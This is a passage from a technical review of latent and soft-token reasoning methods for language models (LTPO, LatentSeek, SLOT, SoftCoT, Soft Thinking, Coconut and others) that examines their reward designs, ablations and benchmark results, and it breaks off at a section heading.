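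The disadvantage is that the updates are noisy. The reward is always positive, so the vectors move towards every candidate, good or bad. A candidate with a reward of 4 gets 80% as much weight as one with a reward of 5. Over many samples the useless movements would cancel out, but LTPO takes one sample per step and at most 20 steps. With eight vectors for Llama-3.1-8B, it searches a space of 32,768 dimensions, where 20 samples provide very little information about the best direction.

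### A reward that does not always rise with certainty

The reward is the average of −log p over the k most probable next tokens at each placeholder, averaged again over the placeholders. Here k is usually 10 and is unrelated to K, the number of vectors. Ye and colleagues treat a higher reward as a sign of greater certainty. The following values for a single position, with k = 10, show that this is only partly true.

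| Next-token probabilities | Reward | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Ten tokens at 0.1 each | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| One token at 0.9, nine others sharing 0.1 equally | 4.06 | 0.54 |
| All 151,936 tokens in the vocabulary equally likely | 11.93 | 11.93 |

In the second row, the most likely token contributes only 0.11 of the 40.6 total, and the other nine contribute the rest. The reward therefore measures how improbable the top ten tokens are on average. It rises from the first row to the second because probability shifts to one token, which makes the other nine less likely. But it is highest in the last row, where probability is spread so widely that even the top ten tokens are extremely improbable. In that case, LTPO would reward the kind of prediction that TTSV tries to eliminate.

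A trained model rarely makes near-uniform predictions on ordinary text, so the reward may follow certainty well enough in practice. That assumption is less safe for LTPO because its candidates are placeholder embeddings with a lot of noise added.

The reward also gives little direct information about the answer, because it comes from the model's predictions at the placeholders, before the model has written anything. At every placeholder except the last, the model is predicting a position that another placeholder already occupies. Ye and colleagues' intuition is that a well-formed line of reasoning should make the model more confident in what follows, but the reward measures this confidence only at the very start of the output.

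Changing k from 5 to 100 altered accuracy on the elementary word problems in ASDiv-Aug by less than one percentage point for each of three models. Ye and colleagues conclude that the method is robust. But the average over 100 tokens depends mostly on very unlikely ones, so it measures something different from the average over five. Accuracy might have barely changed because both rewards work well, or because the choice of reward hardly matters.

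Accuracy on the same benchmark was also stable with 1 to 16 placeholders. Ye and colleagues suggest that the vectors act as a workspace and that optimisation neutralises the ones a problem doesn't need. They did not test this directly, and accuracy would also be stable if the content of the vectors made little difference.

### Which vectors does LTPO keep?

After optimisation, LTPO uses the vectors with the highest reward from any step. On ASDiv-Aug, this was consistently more accurate than using the vectors from the last step. Ye and colleagues do not make clear whether the vectors it keeps are the noisy candidate or the updated state.

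Their wording suggests that the final answer uses the candidate, because they describe keeping the vectors with the highest reward, and in their equations they calculate rewards only for candidates. But the equation for the final answer uses the symbol for the updated state, and the appendices do not resolve the discrepancy.

With Ye and colleagues' default settings, the candidate moves much farther than the updated state. The defaults are eight vectors, 20 steps, a learning rate of 0.005, and a noise level that starts at 5 and shrinks by a tenth at each step. Suppose that the noise level is the standard deviation, that the reward is 5, and that the noise in one coordinate is also 5. The candidate then moves by 5 in that coordinate, while the updated state moves by 0.005 × 5 × 5/25, or 0.005, which is a thousandth as far. At the twentieth step, the candidate still moves about 18 times as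 far as the updated state.

LTPO is hard to describe as gradually refining thoughts, whether it keeps the candidate or the updated state. If it keeps the candidate, it comes close to drawing 20 noisy versions of the placeholders and choosing the one with the highest reward, and the policy gradient contributes little. If it keeps the updated state, it selects those vectors using a reward computed for a different and often distant point.

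The settings also vary a lot between tasks, and even on AIME24 alone the learning rate ranges from 0.0004 to 0.05 across the four models. Ye and colleagues chose starting values on GSM8K training problems and then made what they call minimal adjustments, but they don't say which problems they used for this. When they used the default settings on all five benchmarks with Llama-3.1-8B, the average fell from 48.7% to 46.8%, so part of the reported gain depends on tuning for each task.

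### When confidence and correctness diverge

Ye and colleagues discuss the risk that optimising for confidence leads to a wrong answer. Their example is the MATH-500 problem of finding the smallest positive multiple of 30 whose digits are all 0 or 2, which is 2,220. LTPO's final solution was fluent but gave 120, which contains a 1. Its reward was 6.375, compared with 4.781 for a correct solution.

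The paper also analyses mathematically when increasing the expected reward makes a correct answer more likely. A small step along the gradient of expected reward also raises the chance of a correct answer only if the gradients of the two quantities are less than 90 degrees apart. If the search starts near a peak in expected reward where correct answers are unlikely, it will climb to that peak and stay there.

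The argument is sound but doesn't establish how often the slopes agree. Nobody can check this at test time, because the second landscape depends on the unknown answers. The analysis also assumes that the reward measures confidence, so the flaw in the reward is a separate problem.

### LatentSeek: rewriting the start of a solution

In LatentSeek, Li and colleagues start with an ordinary written chain of thought and adjust the last-layer hidden states behind the first part of it, for example the first 20% of the tokens. At each step, the model turns the adjusted states back into tokens, continues the solution from there, and scores the result between −1 and 0. The search ends when the score passes a threshold or the search reaches its step limit.

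LatentSeek updates each hidden state by the score multiplied by the gradient of the log probability of that state's token. Because scores are never positive, the update always makes the current tokens less likely, and a worse score has a stronger effect. The search therefore works mainly by moving away from solutions it has already rejected. Li and colleagues explain that positive scores would only reinforce the current tokens and stop the search from exploring.

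This can garble the text. Solutions by Llama-3.1-8B often began with fragments such as "thecy" and "theella", and one correct answer followed a passage about the "total downloads of downloads". Li and colleagues take this as a sign that a model's best reasoning path need not look like human reasoning. It could equally be that pushing the first tokens away from the model's most likely choices damages the text, and the model then recovers.

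Two controls on GSM8K test whether the score matters. With a prompt that asks for the answer in JSON, ordinary chain of thought averaged 61.6% accuracy over five models and LatentSeek averaged 77.2%. Replacing the score with a constant −1 lowered LatentSeek's average to 63.0%. Adding random noise to the hidden states once, with no further search, gave about 61%. Li and colleagues conclude that the gains come from gradient guidance, not random perturbation.

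A third experiment suggests a different reading. Li and colleagues replaced the model's score with a perfect verifier, which gives 0 for a correct final answer and −1 for anything else. Until the search finds the right answer, every update is the same as with the constant score, so the verifier doesn't guide the search's direction, and Li and colleagues describe the search as close to blind. Yet accuracy on GSM8K, averaged over two prompts, rose from 80.2% with the model's own scores to 90.2% with the verifier.

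The main disadvantage of the constant score is therefore that the search cannot stop at a good answer. The model's own scores agreed with the true result about 83% of the time on GSM8K, which is accurate enough to make retrying worthwhile. The random-noise control made only one attempt, which was not scored. A fairer control would have drawn new noise until the model scored its solution as correct. The perfect verifier's result is also similar in principle to Pass@N.

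LatentSeek averages fewer than two updates per problem on both GSM8K and MATH-500. But each update requires writing and grading a full solution, which makes it far slower than LTPO.

### SLOT: a fixed shift in word preferences

SLOT adds a single vector, δ, to the last layer's hidden state at every position. For each problem, SLOT starts δ at zero and updates it with three AdamW steps at a learning rate of 0.01. These steps minimise the usual language-modelling loss on the prompt, which trains δ to make each prompt token easier to predict from the ones before it. SLOT then keeps δ fixed while the model writes its answer. Because the rest of the model never changes, the prompt's hidden states only have to be calculated once, and the optimisation takes very little compute.

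With SLOT, the model computes its token scores as W(h + δ), which equals Wh + Wδ. Wδ is the same at every step, so SLOT raises or lowers the score of each token in the vocabulary by a fixed amount for the whole answer. It can change how the model processes the problem only indirectly, by changing which tokens the model chooses.

On GSM8K, SLOT raised the scores of words such as "reasoning" and "think" and lowered those of digits. It lowered the end-of-text token most, which tends to make answers longer. The paper interprets this as encouragement to think more deeply. A simpler explanation is that δ favours the vocabulary of the prompt. The instructions required a strict format with tagged reasoning, so words about thinking would become more likely, and the end-of-text token would become less likely because prompts don't normally contain it.

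With these instructions, Qwen2.5-7B's score on GSM8K rose from 57.5% to 66.2%, and more of its answers followed the required format. Some of the gain may therefore come from answers being easier to mark. On MATH-500 the effect was negligible, with changes ranging from −0.6 to +1.2 points across 12 models.

SLOT looked better on AIME24, where 11 of the 12 models improved, by between one and four problems. These results are noisy, though. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B scored 30.0% with three steps in the main results, but 26.7%, no better than without SLOT, in the ablation with the same number of steps and learning rate. Other settings in the ablation ranged from 23.3% to 40.0%.

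Kang and colleagues criticise SLOT for acting only after the model has done all its reasoning, so they put TTSV's vectors at the input. When optimised separately for each problem, TTSV gained four points on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, while SLOT gained nothing. This supports their argument a little, but most of TTSV's advantage came from sharing one prefix across the whole benchmark.

### Amortized Latent Steering: a vector calculated in advance

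Egbuna and colleagues wanted the benefits of LatentSeek without running a search for every problem. They had the model solve 1,000 GSM8K problems and 500 MATH problems from outside the test sets, and checked the solutions against the known answers. Their steering vector is the average hidden state from correct solutions minus the average from incorrect ones, at the second-to-last layer.

While the model writes, the method compares each new hidden state with this steering vector. If their cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, is below 0.1, the method adds α times the steering vector to the hidden state. This happened at about 30% of tokens. Unlike TTSV and LTPO, the method needs labelled answers, but it needs no optimisation once the vector exists.

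In the main result, accuracy on MATH-500 with Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 76% to 91%. The ablation undermines this result, because accuracy was still 91.0% with α set to zero, when the method adds nothing to the hidden states. With a JSON prompt, accuracy rose from 3.5% to 68.5%, and it was also 68.5% with α = 0.

So the steering vector can't explain either gain, and some other difference between the two set-ups must be responsible. Egbuna and colleagues note that the model "still uses offline training data for reasoning" when α is zero, but do not explain how. On GSM8K, this other difference lowered accuracy, from 91.0% for ordinary chain of thought to 76.0% with α = 0, although the two scores should be the same if steering is the only difference. Raising α to 0.3 brought accuracy back to 90.6%.

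The results for Llama-3.1-8B are mixed. With the ordinary prompt, accuracy fell from 52.0% to 44.8% on MATH-500 and from 54.0% to 51.4% on GSM8K, but both scores rose with the JSON prompt. Egbuna and colleagues did not run the ablation on this model. Setting α to zero is a simple content test that takes little compute, and most papers on steering would benefit from including it.

### Successors in 2026

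Later methods have mostly kept the model frozen and tried to improve the signal. *Visual Latents Know More Than They Say* (2026) applies confidence-based optimisation to models that process images. It rewards increases in confidence from one vector to the next, rather than just high confidence at every vector. This is meant to make each vector add information and to stop them all collapsing into the same state. Like LTPO, it measures confidence at the vectors because generating a full answer at every step would take too much computation.

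*Latent Reward Steering* (2026) replaces confidence with a reward model trained on successful and unsuccessful solutions. During decoding, it uses the reward model's gradients to correct hidden states that look likely to lead to failure, and leaves the others unchanged. The method improved two models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on several reasoning benchmarks, but it slows decoding. The reward model is trained on whole sequences but applied to single tokens, a mismatch that the paper acknowledges.

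The most direct successor to TTSV is TASCO, from Gu and colleagues. They argue that low entropy is not enough, because a model can be highly confident in a wrong solution. They added slight noise to prefixes optimised only for confidence and measured how much the model's confidence in its solution varied. Problems with less variation had higher accuracy, even among problems with similar average confidence.

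TASCO therefore looks for a prefix that makes the model confident and keeps it confident when the prefix vectors change slightly. One version creates eight noisy copies of the prefix at each step, has the model write a solution with each, and adds a penalty for variation in confidence across the copies. The other version moves the prefix a short distance in the direction that raises entropy fastest, then minimises the entropy there. The second version takes less compute because it doesn't need the eight extra solutions.

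Both versions did better than TTSV in Gu and colleagues' tests. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, each averaged about 48% over five benchmarks, against 43.6% for TTSV. Llama improved by up to 3.7 points over ordinary chain of thought. TASCO also made answers 24% to 28% shorter on average, so some of its gain could come from more solutions finishing within the token limit. Its mathematical analysis shows that the two versions control sensitivity to small changes, which Gu and colleagues stress is not the same as correctness.

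They also tested how fragile the prefixes are by adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where the starting values have a standard deviation of 1. On MATH-500, answer consistency across eight noisy copies was 62.9% with a confidence-only prefix and 71.7% or 73.8% with TASCO, depending on the version. Very small changes to the vectors can therefore change individual answers.

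Accuracy may still not depend on them. A change in the prefix could make some right answers wrong and about as many wrong answers right, leaving the total about the same. This would be consistent with the finding in *From Noise to Diversity* that unoptimised random vectors reach the same range of accuracy as optimised ones.

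## How do soft tokens stand in for written reasoning?

TTSV and LTPO search for useful vectors at test time. Two other designs instead take their vectors directly from a language model's computation. The first uses soft thoughts, which come from a helper model and add to written reasoning. The second replaces written reasoning with soft tokens, which are mixtures of word embeddings.

### Soft thoughts from a helper model

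SoftCoT uses two frozen models, for example Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct as the helper and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the main model. Xu and colleagues connect them as follows:

1. The helper reads an instruction, the problem and a row of placeholder tokens, each of which is the vocabulary's entry for an unknown word.
2. SoftCoT takes the helper's last-layer hidden states at the placeholders. These can contain information about the problem, which comes first.
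3. A trained matrix, called the projection, converts each hidden state into a vector of the size that the main model uses.
4. The main model receives its own instruction, the problem and the converted vectors, then writes a chain of thought and an answer.

Only the projection needs training. For the two Llama models, it maps a vector of 2,048 numbers to one of 4,096, so it has about 8.4 million trainable parameters. The training data are problems with worked solutions, and the loss is higher when the main model assigns a lower probability to the solution and answer. Xu and colleagues train a separate projection for each task, which they compare to prompt tuning.

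The "efficient reasoning" in the paper's title comes from the helper producing all its soft thoughts in one pass. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that soft thoughts can't fully replace the written reasoning, because writing works as a search for the answer and soft thoughts can only influence that search.

### Where SoftCoT gains

The table shows percentage accuracy, averaged over five random seeds. In the "helper's words" columns, the helper wrote up to 24 tokens of ordinary reasoning, which the main model received as text. AQuA has multiple-choice algebra questions, StrategyQA has yes/no questions that need common sense, and Date Understanding has questions about calendar dates.

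| Benchmark | Llama-3.1-8B | With helper's words | With SoftCoT | Qwen2.5-7B | With helper's words | With SoftCoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.6 | 80.8 | 81.0 | 83.7 | 84.9 | 85.8 |
| ASDiv-Aug | 86.8 | 87.0 | 87.2 | 87.2 | 88.6 | 88.9 |
| AQuA | 54.7 | 55.8 | 56.3 | 64.5 | 65.0 | 72.4 |
| StrategyQA | 65.6 | 66.6 | 69.0 | 49.7 | 52.7 | 60.6 |
| Date Understanding | 54.4 | 58.2 | 59.0 | 66.4 | 67.0 | 67.5 |
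| Average | 68.2 | 69.7 | 70.5 | 70.3 | 71.6 | 75.1 |

On Llama, a short hint in words gives well over half of SoftCoT's gain. Qwen gains more from SoftCoT, but about four-fifths of its improvement comes from AQuA and StrategyQA. Qwen's starting score on StrategyQA is no better than guessing, so the projection may have taught it how to approach or answer such questions, as prompt tuning would. Training on the task doesn't always help, though. Qwen's accuracy on AQuA fell to 62.6% when Xu and colleagues trained it on that task with LoRA.

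When Xu and colleagues increased the size of the Qwen2.5 helper from 0.5 to 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, accuracy on GSM8K rose only from 85.76% to 85.81% to 85.84%. If the soft thoughts contained the helper's reasoning about the problem, a better helper should produce better ones. The result therefore suggests that most of the benefit comes from the trained projection, or from having extra vectors, since even untuned placeholders raised the average by about 0.3 points on both models.

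SoftCoT's advantage also shrinks with majority voting, where the main model writes several solutions and gives the most common answer. With ten solutions per problem, Llama averaged 75.7% over the five benchmarks without soft thoughts and 76.9% with them, and this gap is about half of what it was with one solution. Even without soft thoughts, voting raised Llama's average by 7.5 points.

### Several soft thoughts, and vectors as memory

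SoftCoT always produces the same soft thoughts for a given problem, so only the written part can vary between attempts. An extension called SoftCoT++ also varies the soft thoughts. It gives the helper several sets of starting tokens, one for each soft thought, and adds a training loss that pushes the resulting vectors apart. The main model writes a solution from each version, and a majority vote decides the answer.

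In tests on Llama-3.1 and Qwen3 models, generating one solution from each of ten different soft thoughts improved results more than generating ten solutions from the same soft thought. Generating ten solutions from each of the ten soft thoughts did better still. The theoretical argument for spreading the vectors out assumes that good soft thoughts follow a bell-shaped distribution and that small perturbations of one vector cover too little of it. If both assumptions hold, more varied vectors match the distribution better, but they don't necessarily lead to more correct answers.

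In a pilot experiment for SoftCoT++, adding small random perturbations to a single soft thought gave about the same accuracy under voting as sampling different words. Random changes to the vectors can therefore supply useful variety without any new learned content.

*MemGen* (Zhang, Fu and Yan, 2025) applies generated vectors to agents, which are models that carry out tasks by acting in an environment. Agents usually store what they have learned in their weights or in a database they retrieve text from. MemGen instead has a trigger that determines when the agent needs a memory, and a "weaver" that generates the memory as a sequence of vectors. Like a soft thought, the memory supports the agent's reasoning without replacing it, but it is meant to draw on earlier experience and can arrive in the middle of a task.

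### How a soft token mixes words

At each step of Soft Thinking, the model averages the token embeddings, weighted by their next-token probabilities, and uses the result as its next input:

next input = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + … + pₙeₙ

Here p is a token's probability and e is its embedding. Suppose that three words are possible and that embeddings have only two numbers.

| Word | Probability | Embedding | Contribution |
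|---|---|---|---|
| add | 0.6 | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0) |
| multiply | 0.3 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.3) |
| subtract | 0.1 | (−1, 1) | (−0.1, 0.1) |

The contributions sum to (0.5, 0.4), which is the soft token. Ordinary sampling would feed back (1, 0) 60% of the time, and greedy decoding would feed it back every time. In practice, Zhang and colleagues keep only the 10 or 15 most probable tokens and rescale their probabilities to sum to one. When the most probable token is the marker that ends the reasoning, the model stops mixing and writes its final answer in ordinary words.

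Zhang and colleagues argue that a soft token approximates an average over every path the reasoning could take. The exact probability of an answer is a sum over all possible chains of thought, which are far too numerous to compute. For the first word of the chain, the approximation is:

Σ p(word) × p(answer | word) ≈ p(answer | soft token)

Suppose the model reaches the right answer with probability 0.9 after "add", 0.2 after "multiply" and 0.1 after "subtract". The left side is 0.54 + 0.06 + 0.01, or 0.61. The right side would equal 0.61 if the answer's probability changed linearly with the input vector. A transformer is far from linear, so the two sides can differ, and this error can grow when the model repeats the approximation over thousands of steps.

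The benefit of a perfect approximation would come from choosing the most probable answer after averaging, which would be like taking a majority vote over all the paths with the compute needed for one. The approximation would not by itself make single attempts more accurate than ordinary sampling, which in the example is already right 61% of the time on average.

### Results that depend on when to stop

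Zhang and colleagues tested Soft Thinking on three models that reason at length before answering. The accuracies below are averages over MATH-500, AIME24, GSM8K and GPQA Diamond, and the token counts are averages over correct solutions only.

| Model | Sampled words | Greedy words | Soft Thinking | Tokens, sampled words | Tokens, Soft Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 83.8 | 84.7 | 86.3 | 6,472 | 5,719 |
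| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 81.3 | 77.7 | 83.0 | 4,995 | 3,875 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 81.3 | 81.9 | 82.4 | 4,486 | 3,683 |

These results come from Soft Thinking combined with a stopping rule called Cold Stop. The models were not trained on mixtures of embeddings, and a long run of them can make a model repeat itself until it reaches the token limit. Cold Stop ends the reasoning and makes the model answer if the entropy of its predictions stays below a threshold for a set number of consecutive steps, such as 256.

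On AIME24, QwQ-32B using Soft Thinking solved 25 of the 30 problems with the Cold Stop stopping rule, but only 22 without it. Reasoning in words solved 24 with greedy decoding and averaged 23 with sampling, so soft tokens did better than ordinary reasoning only with the stopping rule. Zhang and colleagues tried 16 combinations of threshold and step count and reported the best-scoring ones. With only 30 problems, choosing among that many settings could easily add a problem or two by luck. A fairer comparison would have applied the same rule, tuned in the same way, to reasoning in words.

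Another of their experiments replaced the weighted average with an equal average of the five most probable tokens, and the model solved only 2 of the 30 problems. In the example above, an equal average of the three words would give about (0, 0.67), which is far from "add". The damage must be worse in a real model, because many predictions are almost certain, particularly during calculations, and an equal average then gives four-fifths of the weight to tokens that don't belong. The experiment shows that a soft token has to stay close to the right word, but not that the less probable words are useful.

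### Plain mixtures follow the top word

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, tested whether a model follows several paths when it receives a mixture. They collected nearly a million reasoning steps from QwQ-32B on AIME problems. At the steps where the soft token mixed several words, they ran the model with the soft token, with only its most probable word, and with only its second most probable word, and compared the predictions. The soft token's predictions were almost the same as those from the top word, and often about as different as possible from those of the second word.

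This could just mean that the top word had nearly all the weight, so Wu and colleagues also built mixtures weighted 60:40 between two words with different meanings. They used the logit lens, which converts the hidden states of intermediate layers into word predictions as if they came from the last layer. In the first two or three layers, the predictions overlapped increasingly with those from both words. In later layers, the overlap with the 60% word rose towards 100%, while the other overlap fell. The model seems to start on both paths and drop the lower-weighted one within a single pass.

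If the model mainly follows the top word in the mixture at each step, Soft Thinking should behave much like greedy decoding. Wu and colleagues found that it does. The sequence of top words in a soft reasoning trace resembled the greedy solution more closely than a sampled solution did. The resemblance faded as the traces got longer, so the other words in the mixture have some effect.

### Putting the randomness back

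Wu and colleagues reasoned that soft tokens needed the randomness of ordinary sampling. Their preferred method draws a random number g for each token from the Gumbel distribution and adds it to the logarithm of the token's probability p. It then divides each sum by a temperature and applies the softmax function. At a temperature of 0.5, each token's weight is proportional to (p × e^g)².

In the three-word example, suppose the random numbers for "add", "multiply" and "subtract" are 0, 1.2 and 0.3. The values of p × e^g are then 0.60, 1.00 and 0.13. Squaring them and rescaling gives weights of about 0.26, 0.72 and 0.01, and the soft token becomes (0.25, 0.74). "Multiply" now has the largest weight, although "add" is twice as probable.

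With Gumbel noise, the chance that a token gets the largest weight is exactly its original probability, so "multiply" gets the largest weight 30% of the time. The noise therefore selects the top token just as ordinary sampling does, but the other tokens stay in the mixture with smaller weights. As the temperature approaches zero, the method becomes ordinary sampling.

The table gives average accuracy over eight benchmarks: four in mathematics, one in science and three in coding.

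| Model | Greedy words | Sampled words | Plain soft tokens | Soft tokens with Gumbel noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 71.57 | 78.50 | 72.13 | 79.55 |
| QwQ-32B | 82.64 | 82.35 | 80.06 | 83.04 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 76.85 | 82.99 | 79.21 | 83.41 |

Soft tokens with noise scored 3.0 to 7.4 points higher in accuracy than plain soft tokens, but only 0.4 to 1.1 points higher than sampled words. The comparison with sampled words better measures what the mixture adds, because both methods choose the leading word at random with the same probabilities. Some of this small difference may come from tuning, since Wu and colleagues tried seven temperatures before settling on 0.5.

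Greedy behaviour is a good explanation for the DeepSeek model's poor results with plain soft tokens, since greedy words did about as badly. It doesn't explain the results for QwQ-32B, which did slightly better with greedy words than with sampled ones but lost more than two points with plain soft tokens. Repetition is a likely cause of that loss. Wu and colleagues used Zhang and colleagues' software, but they describe ending the reasoning only when the end marker becomes the top token, and don't mention Cold Stop.

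The type of noise also matters. Wu and colleagues tried drawing the weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random sets of numbers that add up to one. This also beat plain soft tokens on all three models, but it beat sampled words only on Skywork-OR1-32B, by 0.13 points. Depending on its settings, Dirichlet noise gave either a lot of randomness with almost all the weight on one word, or a real mixture of words with little randomness, whereas Gumbel noise could give a real mixture with a lot of randomness.

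### Training with noisy soft tokens

All these models learned to reason in words, so training them on soft tokens might help them more. Reinforcement learning, a natural way to do this, has a model attempt each problem many times, then makes the choices behind the better attempts more likely. But with plain soft tokens, the same problem always produces the same chain of vectors, so there are no different attempts to compare.

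Butt and colleagues solve this by adding Gaussian noise to each soft token. The noise in each number is about a third of the typical size of the numbers in an embedding. If h is the soft token before the noise, h′ is the noisy version and σ is the standard deviation of the noise, then:

log probability of h′ = −‖h′ − h‖² / (2σ²) + constant

When a noisy chain leads to a correct answer, training increases this quantity, which moves the model's own mixture towards the noisy one. Suppose the soft token was (0.5, 0.4), the noise changed it to (0.6, 0.2), and the final answer was right. Training would then move the model's mixture at that step closer to (0.6, 0.2).

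At each training step, the model made 32 attempts at each of two problems. A correct answer earned 100 points and a wrong answer in the required format earned 10. Each attempt's score was compared with the average of the other 31 on the same problem, so only better-than-average attempts became more likely. Butt and colleagues trained one version with soft tokens and another with what they call fuzzy tokens. A fuzzy token is nearly the embedding of the single most probable word, with the same noise added.

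The table shows results on MATH-500. All the models wrote ordinary words during the test. For a single attempt, the table gives accuracy with greedy decoding and with sampling at a temperature of 1.

| Model and training problems | Training method | Greedy, one attempt | Sampled, one attempt | Sampled, Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, MATH | None | 38.0 | 25.2 | 82.0 |
| | Ordinary words | 49.1 | 47.8 | 78.7 |
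| | Fuzzy tokens | 48.5 | 37.3 | 81.5 |
| | Soft tokens | 44.5 | 38.9 | 82.2 |
| Llama 8B, GSM8K | None | 44.4 | 31.1 | 79.8 |
| | Ordinary words | 20.2 | 19.8 | 45.4 |
| | Fuzzy tokens | 44.6 | 33.8 | 83.1 |
| | Soft tokens | 44.7 | 34.8 | 83.9 |
| Qwen 3B, MATH | None | 29.0 | 25.5 | 81.0 |
| | Ordinary words | 59.0 | 57.1 | 83.6 |
| | Fuzzy tokens | 58.1 | 55.5 | 84.4 |
| | Soft tokens | 54.7 | 52.2 | 84.4 |

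Butt and colleagues conclude that training with soft or fuzzy tokens matches ordinary training at one attempt and beats it at 32. The one-attempt claim holds for greedy decoding, where their results were broadly comparable across models and datasets, although soft tokens trailed by more than four points in two of the cases above. It doesn't hold for sampling, where a single answer from the Llama 3B model was right 47.8% of the time after ordinary training but only 38.9% after soft training.

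Soft training has an advantage at 32 attempts partly because ordinary training often lowered Pass@32, as the model became more certain and its attempts became more alike. Entropy measurements support this explanation, since entropy fell sharply after ordinary training but stayed near its original level after training with noise. The collapse of the Llama 8B model also makes the average gap larger. On OlympiadBench, however, the Qwen model did better at 32 attempts after ordinary training (61.1%) than after soft training (58.5%).

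All the sampled results use the same temperature, so it is hard to tell whether noisy training preserved different ways of solving the problems or left the probabilities flatter. Sampling the ordinarily trained models at a higher temperature would help separate the two explanations, but the reported tests don't include this.

Other evidence also suggests that noisy training disturbs a model less. On ARC, a set of science questions, the probability that Llama 3B assigned to correct answers fell noticeably after ordinary training on MATH but hardly changed after soft or fuzzy training. Its accuracy was about the same in all cases.

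Soft tokens did not help at test time, even for models trained on them. Llama 3B, trained with soft tokens on GSM8K, scored 77.2% on that benchmark using ordinary words with greedy decoding and 74.5% using soft tokens without noise. Its Pass@32, the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts, was 97.9% with words and 94.2% with noisy soft tokens. Butt and colleagues recommend training with soft tokens and deploying the model with ordinary words, which makes soft tokens more a training method than a replacement for written reasoning.

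### Soft Latent Thinking

In *A Model with No Head and Many Thoughts*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2026) keep the vectors at test time but don't require them to be mixtures of word embeddings. To form a soft token, a model normally has to score every token in a vocabulary of about 150,000. Their method, Soft Latent Thinking, scores a smaller set of learned vectors, for example 12,288 for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. It adds Gumbel noise to the scores, averages the learned vectors using the resulting weights, and feeds the average back into the model.

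The learned vectors start as the embeddings of the most frequent tokens in mathematical text, and reinforcement learning then trains them together with LoRA adapters for the model. The model stops reasoning when a vector points in nearly the same direction as the end marker's embedding, then writes its answer in words.

The table compares average scores over AIME24, AIME25, AMC23, MATH-500 and GSM8K. GRPO is a standard reinforcement learning method, used here to train on ordinary words. SofT-GRPO is an earlier method that trains on soft tokens, using Gumbel noise and the full vocabulary.

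| Method | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, one attempt | Pass@32 | Llama-3.2-3B, one attempt | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, in words | 58.1 | 83.2 | 25.8 | 56.3 |
| GRPO, in words | 61.3 | 82.4 | 32.6 | 55.3 |
| SofT-GRPO | 61.4 | 85.2 | 32.8 | 57.1 |
| Soft Latent Thinking | 57.3 | 86.2 | 26.6 | 60.7 |

Soft Latent Thinking has the best Pass@32 on both models, but the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a single attempt is slightly lower than without training. The abstract's claim that the method improves Pass@k at every k is therefore wrong for this model. In a preliminary test of the larger Qwen3.5-9B on AIME24, single-attempt accuracy also fell, from 76.4% to 68.4%, and Pass@32 stayed at 93.3%, but the average number of tokens fell from about 23,300 to 9,300.

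Scoring fewer vectors reduces the computation in that part of each step several-fold, but decoding became only about 5% faster because the rest of the model still has to run. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's solutions were about 6,100 tokens long, shorter than SofT-GRPO's 6,500 but longer than ordinary GRPO's 5,300.

### Is it the noise or the mixture?

Fuzzy and soft tokens have the same noise, but only soft tokens contain a real mixture, so comparing them is the most direct way to see what the mixture contributes. Butt and colleagues report results for five combinations of model and training set on three benchmarks. Across these 15 results, Pass@32 averages 70.3% after ordinary training, 78.9% after fuzzy training and 79.2% after soft training. With one greedy attempt, the averages are 46.9%, 49.8% and 48.7%, respectively. Nearly all the benefit remains without the mixture, so it must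 come mainly from training with noise.

Koriagin and colleagues' experiments support the same conclusion. They kept the LoRA corrections of their trained 1.5-billion-parameter model and replaced its learned vectors with the original word embeddings. Pass@32 on AIME24 fell from 80.0% to 76.7%, a difference of one problem out of 30. With soft tokens over the full vocabulary and the same LoRA corrections, Pass@32 was 80.0% again. The learned vectors made the reasoning about 10% shorter than either alternative. But training them without the LoRA corrections gave a Pass@32 of 70.0%, the same as untrained soft tokens, so the accuracy gain depended on changing the model itself.

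Noise cannot replace the content entirely. Butt and colleagues found that fuzzy training worked about equally well with noise from a tenth of the typical embedding size up to the full size. With noise at three times the typical size, Llama 3B's greedy accuracy on GSM8K fell to 65.4%, below the 71.4% it had before training. When a vector replaces a word in the reasoning, the model has to recover roughly which word it stands for, because the next step depends on that word. SoftCoT's main model depends less on the content of its soft tokens, because it can still read the problem and write every step in words.

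## What happens when a model feeds back its own hidden states?

A soft token is an average of word embeddings, so it stays close to the inputs a pretrained model has learned to process. Coconut instead feeds back the model's hidden states, which it calls continuous thoughts. In principle, these can carry anything the model has computed, but an ordinary model has never received its own hidden states as input, so it first has to learn to use them.

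### How Coconut works

A Coconut model solves a problem in four steps:

1. It reads the problem, followed by a marker that opens the latent mode.
2. It uses the last layer's hidden state at the marker as the input at the next position.
3. It runs all its layers on that position, which can attend to everything before it. The new hidden state becomes the next input, and so on for a fixed number of thoughts, for example six.
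4. A closing marker switches the model back to words, and it writes the answer.

Nobody knows what a good continuous thought looks like, so there is no target to train it on. Hao and colleagues get round this by starting with worked solutions and replacing the written steps one stage at a time. With two thoughts per step, a three-step solution changes like this:

| Stage | What follows the question |
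|---|---|
| 0 | Step 1, step 2, step 3, answer |
| 1 | 2 thoughts, step 2, step 3, answer |
| 2 | 4 thoughts, step 3, answer |
| 3 | 6 thoughts, answer |

The loss is computed only on the words that remain, so a thought is useful if it helps the model predict later steps, even if it doesn't encode the step it replaced. Because the loop never picks a word, the error signal can travel back through the whole chain of thoughts. Training is slow because an example with six thoughts needs seven sequential passes through the model.

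TTSV and LTPO can adjust their vectors directly and leave the model frozen. The model computes a continuous thought itself, so changing the thought requires changing the model's weights. The model must also be trained to use the thought as input. Training small corrections to the weights may be enough. *The Weight of Silence* (Kshirsagar, 2026) applied Coconut's recipe to a 14-billion-parameter chess model using only LoRA.

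### The first results, and what the controls did

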